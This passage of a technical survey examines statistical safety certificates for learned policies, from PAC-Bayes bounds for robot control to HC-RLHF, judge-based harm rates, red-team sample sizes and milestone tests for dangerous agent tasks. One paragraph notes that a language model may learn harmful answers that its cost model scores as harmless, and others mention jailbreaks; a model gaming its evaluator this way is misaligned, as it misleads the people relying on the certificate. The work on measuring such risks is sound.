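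For T trajectories of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R_max, the penalty in their theorem is

√( R_max² × (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) × mixing time × (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) )

The certified return is the data term minus this penalty. The table gives it for long episodes at γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and T = 100. The largest possible return is then about 100 times the maximum reward, so the last column can also be read as a rough percentage of the largest possible return.

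| Mixing time | Distance | Penalty, in maximum rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 82 |

The first row cannot be achieved, because the definition in the appendix multiplies the number of steps by at least 4, which makes the smallest possible penalty 2.6. With a mixing time of 1,000, the penalty is as large as the whole scale once the distance reaches 17. In a network with 73,000 weights, training reaches that distance if it moves each weight by about 2 per cent of σ.

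A simpler bound does not depend on the mixing time. The episodes are independent, so a developer can treat each one as a single sample with a return between 0 and 100 times the maximum reward. At a distance of 10, the earlier formula gives a penalty of 37. The new theorem gives a smaller penalty only if the mixing time is below about 200.

### PB-SAC

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular training method for robot control in which one network chooses actions and others predict returns. Their version, PB-SAC, trains the centre of ρ with SAC as usual. Every 20,000 steps, it collects 100 new episodes of up to 500 steps, adjusts ρ to improve the bound and computes a new certificate at δ = 0.1. The return-predicting networks then take time to adapt to the changed policy. Without a special phase for this adaptation, performance dropped after every update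 and slowly recovered.

PB-SAC was tested on four simulated robots for a million steps each. On the half-cheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and kept improving. The bound did not impair learning. PB-SAC learned about as well as ordinary SAC on all four robots, and better on a version of the ant task with very delayed rewards. The validity of the certificates depends on three conditions of the theorem.

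#### The mixing time

A robot's mixing time is unknown, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly successive rewards stop being correlated. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimate makes the certificate overconfident. They therefore check the estimate against other signals, such as features of the robot's situation, and keep the largest value seen so far, because an overestimate only widens the margin. When they fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000 on the half-cheetah, they judged the certificates still meaningful at 1,000.

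These precautions reduce the risk, but δ does not cover an error in the mixing-time estimate. Suppose that in one shift in 1,000 a warehouse cart gets jammed in a corner and stays there. There is a 90 per cent chance that 100 shifts will contain no jam, in which case the correlations will describe only normal driving. But mixing time depends on the two starting situations that take longest to become indistinguishable, and one of those is the jam. Keeping the largest estimate helps only if an earlier batch contained a jam.

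#### The weighted return

PB-SAC collects its episodes with the network at the centre of ρ and uses importance weights to estimate the returns of the other networks. The theorem assumes that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max, which large weights would violate. Zitouni and colleagues say that developers can clip large weights, and that a lower bound remains valid because clipping can only lower the estimate. This is correct for non-negative returns, and the same reasoning justifies the cutoff bound of Thomas and colleagues.

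However, the proof also needs a limit on how much the estimate can change when one logged step changes. It assumes that step h can change an episode's return by at most γ^(h−1) × R_max. This is correct without weights, because step h then contributes only one discounted reward. With weights, one step can change the weight of the whole episode. Suppose that an episode earns the maximum reward at all 500 steps and has a weight of 1. If its last action were instead one that the evaluated network almost never takes, the weight would fall to nearly 0, and the weighted return would fall by about 99 times the maximum reward. The proof's limit for that step is 0.007 times the maximum reward, which is about 15,000 times too small.

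One passage in the appendix avoids the problem by assuming that the whole weighted return never exceeds R_max. Under this assumption, its average cannot exceed R_max either, and the certified return could never be more than about 1 per cent of the largest possible return.

Instead of simple clipping, the implementation standardises the logarithms of the weights and rescales the results so that the weights add up to 1. Zitouni and colleagues write that this has the same conservative property, but self-normalised weights can raise an estimate. If two logged episodes return 80 and 0 and each has a weight of 0.2, the ordinary estimate is 8. After rescaling, both weights are 0.5 and the estimate is 40. Standardising also hides poor overlap. An episode one standard deviation above the average log-weight gets about 7 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below it, even if the true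 ratio is in the millions.

#### The moving reference

PB-SAC regularly moves the reference distribution, μ, towards the trained one. Zitouni and colleagues say that this keeps the distance between them from exploding while preserving the bound's validity. They are right as long as each certificate uses new episodes, as in the pseudocode. The reference then depends only on older data, so it is still fixed in advance, as the bound requires. With the initial settings, each move takes μ 99 per cent of the way to the trained distribution, so a small distance shows only that the policy has changed little since the last move.

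The new episodes also make the distance penalty unnecessary. PB-SAC uses some of them to adjust ρ and computes the certificate on the others. Those held-out episodes were not used to choose ρ, so a developer could use ρ as its own reference, which makes the distance zero. A simpler method would be to draw a new network from ρ for each of 100 further episodes and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their returns. At δ = 0.05 the margin would be 12 times the maximum reward, and the developer would not have to estimate a distance, importance weights or a mixing time.

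A run of a million steps produces about 50 certificates, each of which can be wrong with probability δ = 0.1. If the developer decides in advance to use the last one, no correction is needed. A developer who wants to stop at the best certificate should instead allow each one a failure probability of δ/50. At a distance of 10, this widens the margin by only 14 per cent.

### Certifying a prediction instead of a policy

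*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* instead uses PAC-Bayes to bound the squared error of a network that predicts a finished policy's return. It trains the network and computes the bound using fresh validation episodes.

The bound replaces the square root in the earlier formula with a comparison suited to small errors:

kl(observed error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), and errors lie between 0 and 1. With 100 independent samples, δ = 0.025, a distance of zero and no observed error, the true error is at most 0.065. The square-root version of the same inequality gives 0.18.

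To keep the distance small, the method works recursively. It splits the validation data into portions and trains a sequence of distributions, each of which serves as the reference for the next. It then writes the error of the newest distribution as

new error = (new error − c × previous error) + c × previous error

with c a fraction such as one half. Suppose that the previous error is certified to be at most 0.10 and the part in brackets at most 0.01. With c = ½, the new error is at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. Each further step halves the influence of the earliest bounds, which rest on the least data.

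The bound assumes independent samples, but successive situations in an episode are nearly the same. Keeping only some situations from each episode would weaken the dependence, though it would not guarantee independence.

A low bound here means the policy's return is predictable, not that it is high. A cart that breaks down at the depot door on every shift would get a very low bound, because a network can easily learn to predict a return of zero. A cart that delivers nine parcels on most shifts and two on the others, for reasons its sensors do not record, would get a higher bound.

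A PAC-Bayes bound on the predictor's squared error adds very little to a plain average of the returns in the same episodes if the goal is to certify how well the policy performs. Because the policy was fixed before validation, Hoeffding's inequality certifies its expected return directly, with a margin of 0.136 after 100 episodes and 0.043 after 1,000, at δ = 0.025. A developer could instead certify the expected return through the predictor, since the average prediction differs from the average return by at most the square root of the squared error. But if returns vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 among episodes with the same recorded situation, even a perfect predictor has a squared error of 0.09, so the resulting margin is at least 0.3 however many episodes the developer collects.

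The predictor is useful for a different task, estimating how the rest of an episode will go from the robot's current situation, which an overall average cannot do. An operator could use it to decide when to intervene, and the certificate would bound its average error. Even then, the operator could avoid the distance term in the bound by training the predictor on half the episodes and testing it on the other half.

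### Choosing a policy stably

Another way to reuse data is to limit how much any single record can influence the choice of policy. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) does this for companies that choose a policy from the results of an experiment. In its example, a company wants to improve retention by texting the users most likely to respond, without greatly increasing messaging costs. Cost is a guardrail, an outcome that must not get much worse.

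Their safety condition resembles the Seldonian requirement but covers several outcomes at once. For each guardrail, the user sets a tolerated loss, such as 2 per cent. The probability that the chosen policy falls short of the old policy by more than the tolerated loss on at least one guardrail must be at most a set level, which plays the role of δ.

SNPL ("safe noisy policy learning") builds on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's individual data. SNPL adds random noise to policy selection so that replacing one record barely changes the probability of selecting any given policy. A policy that wins only because a few users happened to respond well then has little advantage. Because the selection depends so weakly on particular records, the same records can be used to compute confidence bounds for the selected policies, after a correction for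 the remaining dependence.

The finite-sample version combines the empirical Bernstein inequality with a correction for the number of policies that survive the selection. With 1,000 candidates, three guardrails and δ = 0.05, correcting for all 3,000 comparisons makes the main part of the margin 37 per cent wider than correcting for the 15 that remain if five policies survive. The correction for stability offsets some of this reduction in the margin. Cho and colleagues also offer a less conservative version, which uses doubly robust estimates and has only an asymptotic guarantee.

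On real text-message data from a large consumer technology company, SNPL found policies that met the guarantees up to 300 per cent more often than methods that offer the same guarantees, such as data splitting, and the gain from the policies it chose was up to 150 per cent larger. It also needed much smaller samples. Its advantage was greatest when there were many candidates and the effects were small relative to the noise.

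SNPL applies only to a finite list of policies and to single decisions, where one action does not affect the situations that follow. The list could contain 1,000 trained networks, but the developer would have to train them on data other than the records used for selection. Otherwise the list would depend on those records, and the noise added during selection does not limit that dependence. Making the training stable as well would require adding noise to every update of the networks' weights.

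## Certifying fine-tuned language models

SNPL reuses its records because each new experiment on customers is slow and expensive. Developers of language models can usually collect new test data more easily, because a finished model can generate thousands of new answers without anyone having to act on them.

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers who fine-tune a model (train it further towards some behaviour) usually treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action, so an episode has one step. To certify the model, they score the finished model's answers to prompts held out from training. If the prompts are independent, each answer is one sample, and the bounds for direct runs apply. With scores between 0 and 1, 4,000 answers give a Hoeffding margin of 0.019 at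 δ = 0.05, whatever the size of the model.

Reusing answers that an older model wrote would be much harder, because an answer's importance weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token multiplied the mean squared weight by only 1.1, the mean squared weight for a 200-token answer would be about 190 million.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted rewards. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate choices for helpfulness and harmfulness, and uses the first to train a reward model and the second to train a cost model. The language model learns to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit,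 but the method does not control the probability that the finished model exceeds that limit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add the Seldonian safety test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Train the reward model and the cost model. The cost model gives each answer a number C, and the predicted probability that people find answer A more harmful than answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(C(B) − C(A))). If A costs 2 more than B, this is 88 per cent.
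2. Train the language model for high reward under an inflated version of the cost limit: average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ, where τ is the limit that the user wants.
3. Let the finished model answer the held-out prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost with a t-test. The model passes if the bound is at most τ.

The inflation in step 2 makes refusals rarer, as does the doubled margin in Thomas and colleagues' 2019 regression algorithms. K is four times the t-test's margin for one training batch plus twice its margin for the safety test, both in standard deviations. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 answers and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. Passing the test takes a gap of only 0.02 standard deviations, so the training target is about 25 times further below the limit than the test requires.

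With 4,000 answers, the t-test's normal approximation is good unless a few extreme costs dominate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, but this requires costs with a known range, which a cost model's output doesn't have. Suppose a developer clips all costs to between −30 and 30, and their standard deviation is 10. Hoeffding's margin would then be 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the t-test, and the certificate would cover only the clipped costs.

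The first experiment measured how often HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B 30 times with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 examples resampled from a larger dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. These trials were not fully independent, because they shared a pool of examples. Because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment also provides no evidence about how it handles borderline ones.

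The second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and included one trial at each of five limits.

| Cost limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Even if we count these as five repetitions of the same trial, HC-RLHF's record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Safe RLHF trains against the limit itself, with no allowance for error, so unsurprisingly it sometimes violates it. The inflated limit in step 2 may explain the whole difference. A developer could get a similar effect by giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit and then running the safety test on the result.

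HC-RLHF's models were at least as helpful as Safe RLHF's. On 100 new prompts, another language model, GPT-4o mini, preferred the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B to the Safe RLHF version for helpfulness by 55 to 30, and for harmlessness by 46 to 29, with the rest tied. If the two models were equally harmless, a harmlessness gap at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

### What an average cost can hide

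An HC-RLHF certificate limits the average cost, which means that many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Suppose that answers with a cost above 0 are harmful, and that a model's answers have a cost of −10 for 98 per cent of prompts and 40 for the other 2 per cent. Its average cost is −9. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is −8.86, so the model passes at a limit of −7 even though one answer in 50 is very harmful. A second model whose answers all have a cost of −5 would fail at the same limit, even though none of them is harmful.

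A developer can avoid this by certifying the share of harmful answers. The first model gave 80 harmful answers in 4,000, so the exact binomial upper bound on its harm rate is 2.3 per cent, and it would fail a limit of 1 per cent. The developer could instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst few per cent of answers. The CVaR for the worst 5 per cent is 10 for the first model and −5 for the second.

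In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Safe RLHF to train Qwen2.5-3B against an average cost limit of −10, but the cost model still rated about 7 per cent of its answers as unsafe. When they instead used a CVaR weighting to lower the model's highest costs, the unsafe share fell to about 3 per cent, but the model became somewhat less helpful. Their method changes only the training objective, so certifying the model would still require a held-out test.

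The zero point of the cost scale is also uncertain. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between answers, which depend only on differences in cost. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave the model's predictions of these comparisons unchanged, but it would turn an average of −3 into 2 and reverse the result of a test at τ = 0. Safe RLHF's cost model was trained with extra terms that raised the costs of harmful answers and lowered those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises cost models based on comparisons and instead trains one on absolute labels of safe and unsafe answers, so a cost limit has a clearer meaning.

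### When the judge is wrong

A cost model is one kind of automatic judge. Many evaluations instead ask a second language model whether each answer is harmful. In both cases, δ accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample but not for the judge's mistakes. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge flags 80 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 4.5 per cent of all answers. More judge labels narrow the interval around 4.5 per cent, not around the true rate of 2 per cent. This error is conservative because it overstates the harm, but a judge with the same misses and no false alarms would understate it, at 1.6 per cent.

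HC-RLHF also trains the language model against the same cost model that later tests it. The language model may have learned to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, and held-out prompts cannot reveal this because the same cost model scores the new answers. People therefore have to label some of the finished model's own answers. They can judge whether an answer is harmful but can't assign it a cost such as −7, which is another reason to certify a harm rate.

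Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge labels:

corrected rate = judge's rate on many answers − average of (judge's label − human label) on the human-labelled answers

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. SureSim corrects simulated robot trials in the same way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and gives its exact variance. The table applies that formula to the judge above, with 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels. Each cell shows the average estimate and an approximate margin at δ = 0.05.

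| True harm rate | Judge alone | Humans alone | Both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.54% ± 0.34 | 2% ± 0.73 | 2% ± 1.00 |
| 25% | 22.25% ± 0.68 | 25% ± 2.25 | 25% ± 1.55 |

When 25 per cent of answers are harmful, adding the judge narrows the margin about as much as 1,100 extra human labels would. At a harm rate of 2 per cent, the margin is wider with the judge than with human labels alone. The judge disagrees with people on 3.3 per cent of answers, which is more than the 2 per cent that are harmful, so correcting for these disagreements adds more noise than the extra answers remove.

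A refinement gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that with enough human labels the result is never worse than using the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the basic method can still do worse when there are very few labels. Its software reports no judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 human-labelled items, and its corrected tests kept to their stated error rates in about 3.7 million simulated trials. But 15 labels are far too few for a rare harm. At a harm rate of 2 per cent, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 15 answers is harmful, and the labels then give no information about how often the judge misses harm.

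Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Noisy but Valid*, which is to adjust the threshold. If TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags, a limit α on the true harm rate corresponds to this limit on the flagged share:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

For the same judge and a harm limit of 5 per cent, α′ is 6.85 per cent. With 10,000 judge labels and exact knowledge of the two error rates, a model would pass if the judge flagged less than 6.4 per cent of its answers. If the developer estimates the error rates from 1,000 human labels, 20 of them for harmful answers, the added uncertainty lowers this threshold to about 5.7 per cent.

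Feng, Shen and colleagues also derive a condition under which this test is more likely than a test on the human labels alone to pass a good model. At a harm rate of 2 per cent, the judge in the example does not meet this condition, but a judge that caught 95 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless ones would. In their experiments, which included answers by a 7-billion-parameter model to safety prompts, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than the adjusted threshold. The advantage of their method is that it shows which kind of judge error is causing the trouble. They describe its error control as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds an error term of unspecified size that vanishes only as the samples grow. They recommend exact binomial bounds for future versions that deal with rare failures.

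Developers can also narrow the confidence intervals by choosing which answers people label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets how many answers of each type to label, instead of taking them in the proportion they occur.

### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

Red-team evaluations, which use prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, often report that the model gave none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the upper bound that such a result places on the harm rate. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, its harm rate on such prompts would be at most 0.57 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, the bound would be 0.14 per cent.

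These figures assume independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has m prompts, and answers to the same template have a correlation of ρ, the prompts are worth roughly as many independent ones as their number divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones (520 divided by 3.4), and the bound rises from 0.57 to about 1.9 per cent. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly when reporting a bound.

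Repeated answers to one prompt are correlated too. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts with five answers each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts. The report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience. When a human tester adapts each prompt to the previous answers, the independent unit is the whole session, so a hundred attempts in one session count as one trial.

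Some certificates cover only the randomness of a model's answers to a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute exact binomial bounds of this kind. With the same model and prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common). The temperature is therefore part of the policy, and changing it invalidates the certificate. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer to each prompt over 50 random jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bounds averaged 0.39 and the upper bounds 0.90. For one prompt, the interval ran from 0.04 to 0.95.

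Searching over prompts or settings raises the number of samples needed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) chooses among instructions for a judge that blocks attacks, and certifies the share of attacks that the judge misses. It uses exact binomial bounds on separate data and divides δ among the candidate instructions. For 1,000 test attacks, no misses and δ = 0.05, the certified miss rate is 0.30 per cent with one candidate instruction and 0.69 per cent with 50. *C-SafeGen* (2026) makes a similar correction when it certifies several configurations of a safety filter.

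A larger sample cannot make up for a model that is too inaccurate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studied models that may decline to answer to keep their error rate below a target. On question answering, the models were wrong 62 per cent of the time on average, so meeting a target of 10 per cent would require declining at least 58 per cent of questions. Almost no configuration was certified at that target, and only 13 per cent of configurations were certified even at a target of 40 per cent.

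### Long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. If each step fails with probability λ, independently of the others, a task of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − λ)^T. If λ is 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-step task fails 63 per cent of the time.

Certifying single steps takes almost as much data as certifying whole tasks. Suppose a developer wants to show that a 100-step task fails at most 1 per cent of the time. Testing whole tasks takes 299 runs without a failure, or 29,900 steps. Testing single steps means showing that each fails at most about 1 time in 10,000, which takes about 29,800 steps without a failure. The single-step calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, while the whole-task calculation does not. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally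 Required* (2026) points out that each step of an agent depends on what came before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives a limit on how far such dependence can move the true reliability away from the product of the steps' success rates. For a typical 20-step task, this limit becomes uninformative once the correlation reaches about 0.13.

Conversations raise the same problem. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever came before, multiplying gives a lower bound of only 0.36 on the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups conversations into typical modes and bounds the risk within and between them, which roughly doubles the lower bound.

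Whole-task tests avoid these assumptions but take many runs when the differences are small. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which of several actions gives an agent the best chance of recovering from a failure. In simulations where the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to certify it in 97.9 per cent of cases. With a lead of 6 points, even 512 runs were enough in less than 0.1 per cent of cases. Leads of 5 to 10 points are typical of real agents.

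To show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, developers can divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and record whether it reaches the next. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse such tests in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Their example uses published results in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make in deployment with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 per cent.

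If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results certify a minimum of 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The agent would need four successes in a row, and the results limit the probability of that to about 0.006 per cent per run through the task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the same results certify a minimum of only 10 attempts. By comparison, forty failures at the whole task would limit its success probability only to 8.8 per cent per run.

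This large gain depends on an assumption that the test does not check, namely that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The assumption can fail if a single missing skill explains all the failures. An agent that acquires the skill may then pass all four milestones, so multiplying four small probabilities greatly understates the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can be lower than agents' actual success rates on whole tasks.

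## Checking the assumptions behind a certificate

The error probability δ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If the data violate the theorem's assumptions, the true error rate can be far above δ with no visible change in the certificate. Some assumptions are specific to one method, such as the function class behind a learned value function, the mixing time in a PAC-Bayes bound or the accuracy of a learned cost model. The checks below apply more widely, except that the one on action probabilities matters only for logged data.

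### What counts as one sample

A bound needs independent samples from the population that the claim is about. Suppose a cart policy works 100 shifts in each of 10 warehouses, with an average return of 0.80. If the shifts are independent, n is 1,000 and Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.039, so the certified return for these 10 warehouses is 0.76. If the owner wants to sell the cart to other warehouses, the population is warehouses and n is 10. The margin is then 0.39 and the certified return is 0.41. With Hoeffding's inequality, running more shifts in the same 10 warehouses would not raise this certified return.

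*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms for this second kind of claim, where a developer trains in some environments and wants a guarantee for others from the same distribution. As in *PAC-Bayes Control*, the sample size is the number of environments. The guarantees cover several definitions of safety. For example, a developer could call a warehouse unsafe if the cart hits anything during a week there. If 40 randomly chosen warehouses kept out of training are all safe, the exact binomial bound certifies that at most 7.2 per cent of new warehouses are unsafe.

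*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) found that agents that performed perfectly in a few training environments could still fail dangerously in new environments drawn from the same distribution.

An assessor can detect the wrong unit by comparing group averages. If single shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, averages of 100 independent shifts should vary between warehouses with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If that standard deviation is 0.15 instead, the variance is 25 times as large as expected, and the 1,000 shifts give only about as much information as 40 independent ones.

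The same applies to people. A user who visits a website 50 times is one sample if the claim is about new users.

### Whether the world will stay the same

A certificate describes a policy's performance during the test period. Suppose a cart's average return over 400 shifts is 0.80, which certifies an expected return of at least 0.74 against a threshold of 0.70. The average was 0.84 over the first 200 shifts and 0.76 over the last 200. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per shift, this difference is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. If the decline is linear, the expected return had already fallen to 0.72 by the end of the test and will drop below 0.70 about 50 shifts later.

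*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian approach to environments that change over time. It first shows that assuming the environment changes slowly is not enough. If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each action's outcome probabilities change by a total of 0.001 per episode, a policy's expected return can change by up to 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after 20 episodes old data may be almost useless for estimating the policy's current return.

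One approach assumes that each policy's performance over time is a weighted sum of known curves, such as sine waves of different lengths, plus noise that is independent from one episode to the next. Assuming no change is the special case in which the only curve is a horizontal line. The approach also assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the change and that the performance trend has no jumps. A robot's slowly wearing battery could satisfy these assumptions, but a broken arm or a new sensor would not.

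Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Use importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit the curves to these estimates and extend them to a future episode.
3. Flip the sign of each fitting error at random, add the errors back to the fitted trend, and fit again. Many repetitions show how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Do the same for the old policy, and switch only if the new policy's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound.

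The intervals reach their stated coverage only as the number of episodes grows. Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests change with the seasons. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each algorithm chose a policy worse than the old one, against a limit of 5 per cent.

| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
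| Forecast, no safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The ordinary safety test did worst when the change was slow. Fast changes made the estimates vary more, which widened the intervals and led the algorithm to keep the old policy more often. Slow drift widened them less, so the test approved policies that suited past conditions. SPIN came close to the limit but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. When there was no drift, SPIN's allowance for it lowered the average improvement to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test.

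An assessor can test how well the curves behind such a forecast fit past data, but a good fit cannot rule out a future jump. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) handles a sudden change with a user-supplied limit ε on how much the probability of a return below any given level can change. With returns between 0 and 1, this lowers a certified mean by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, the cart's 0.74 becomes 0.69, which is no longer enough. The user has to choose ε from knowledge of the new setting, because it cannot be estimated from data collected in the old one.

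### Where the action probabilities came from

When nobody recorded the behaviour policy's action probabilities, as with hospital doctors, analysts have to estimate them before they can use importance weights. Errors in the estimates multiply over an episode. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* proves a limit on the resulting bias when the probabilities come from separate data. If every estimate is within a relative error e of the true probability, the average estimate over an H-step episode can be too high by a factor of up to

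(1 / (1 − e))^H

| Steps | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 23,000 | 10^22 |

This worst case can occur. Suppose the old cart policy turns left with probability 0.5 at each of 20 junctions, and an analyst estimates that probability as 0.475. If the new policy always turns left, every logged shift that matches it gets a weight 2.8 times too large, and a true return of 0.30 is estimated as 0.84. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) uses a similar example to show that the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. When some probability estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel.

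Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, simulated a navigation task with five actions and 15 steps. They found that an average error of only 0.06 in the behaviour policy's estimated action probabilities could change the estimated return by more than 50 per cent.

One study estimated how doctors chose among 25 combinations of drug doses for sepsis patients. A neural network's probabilities were often overconfident, and were worst for the sickest patients, for whom there were few records. For that group, the network's distribution over doses differed by 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a reference based on similar patients in held-out data. A simpler method, which looks up what doctors did for similar patients, differed by only 0.20. This comparison favours the simpler method, because the reference also relies on similar patients.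 But the simpler method also gave more accurate importance-weighted estimates of the return, with mean squared errors of 2.48 and 2.04 in two tests, against 4.04 and 4.65 for the network.

In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that estimating the old policy's action probabilities from the same log used for the evaluation often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities. Suppose a cart meets one junction per shift, left turns return 0.8, and the old policy turns left half the time. By chance, the cart turned left in 60 of 100 logged shifts. For a policy that always turns left, using the true probability gives an estimate of 0.6 × (1/0.5) × 0.8 = 0.96, while using the observed share gives the correct value, 0.6 × (1/0.6) × 0.8 = 0.80.

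This is a reason to use estimated probabilities for a point estimate, but it is not enough to justify them for a certificate. The bounds in the earlier sections assume the weighted returns are independent and correct on average, and neither is guaranteed if all the weights depend on one model fitted to the same log.

The learned density ratios that replace whole-episode weights have a similar problem. Calibrating them can reduce the error in a policy's estimated value, but δ does not cover the error that remains. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that calibration reduced the mean error from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole.

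An assessor can check estimated probabilities by counting the left turns among held-out steps where the model gives a left turn a probability of 0.5. With 1,600 such steps, an error of 0.025 would be two standard errors. Detecting an error of 0.005 equally clearly takes 40,000 steps, and an error of that size would still inflate the weight of a 20-step match by up to 22 per cent.

### Whether the records are right

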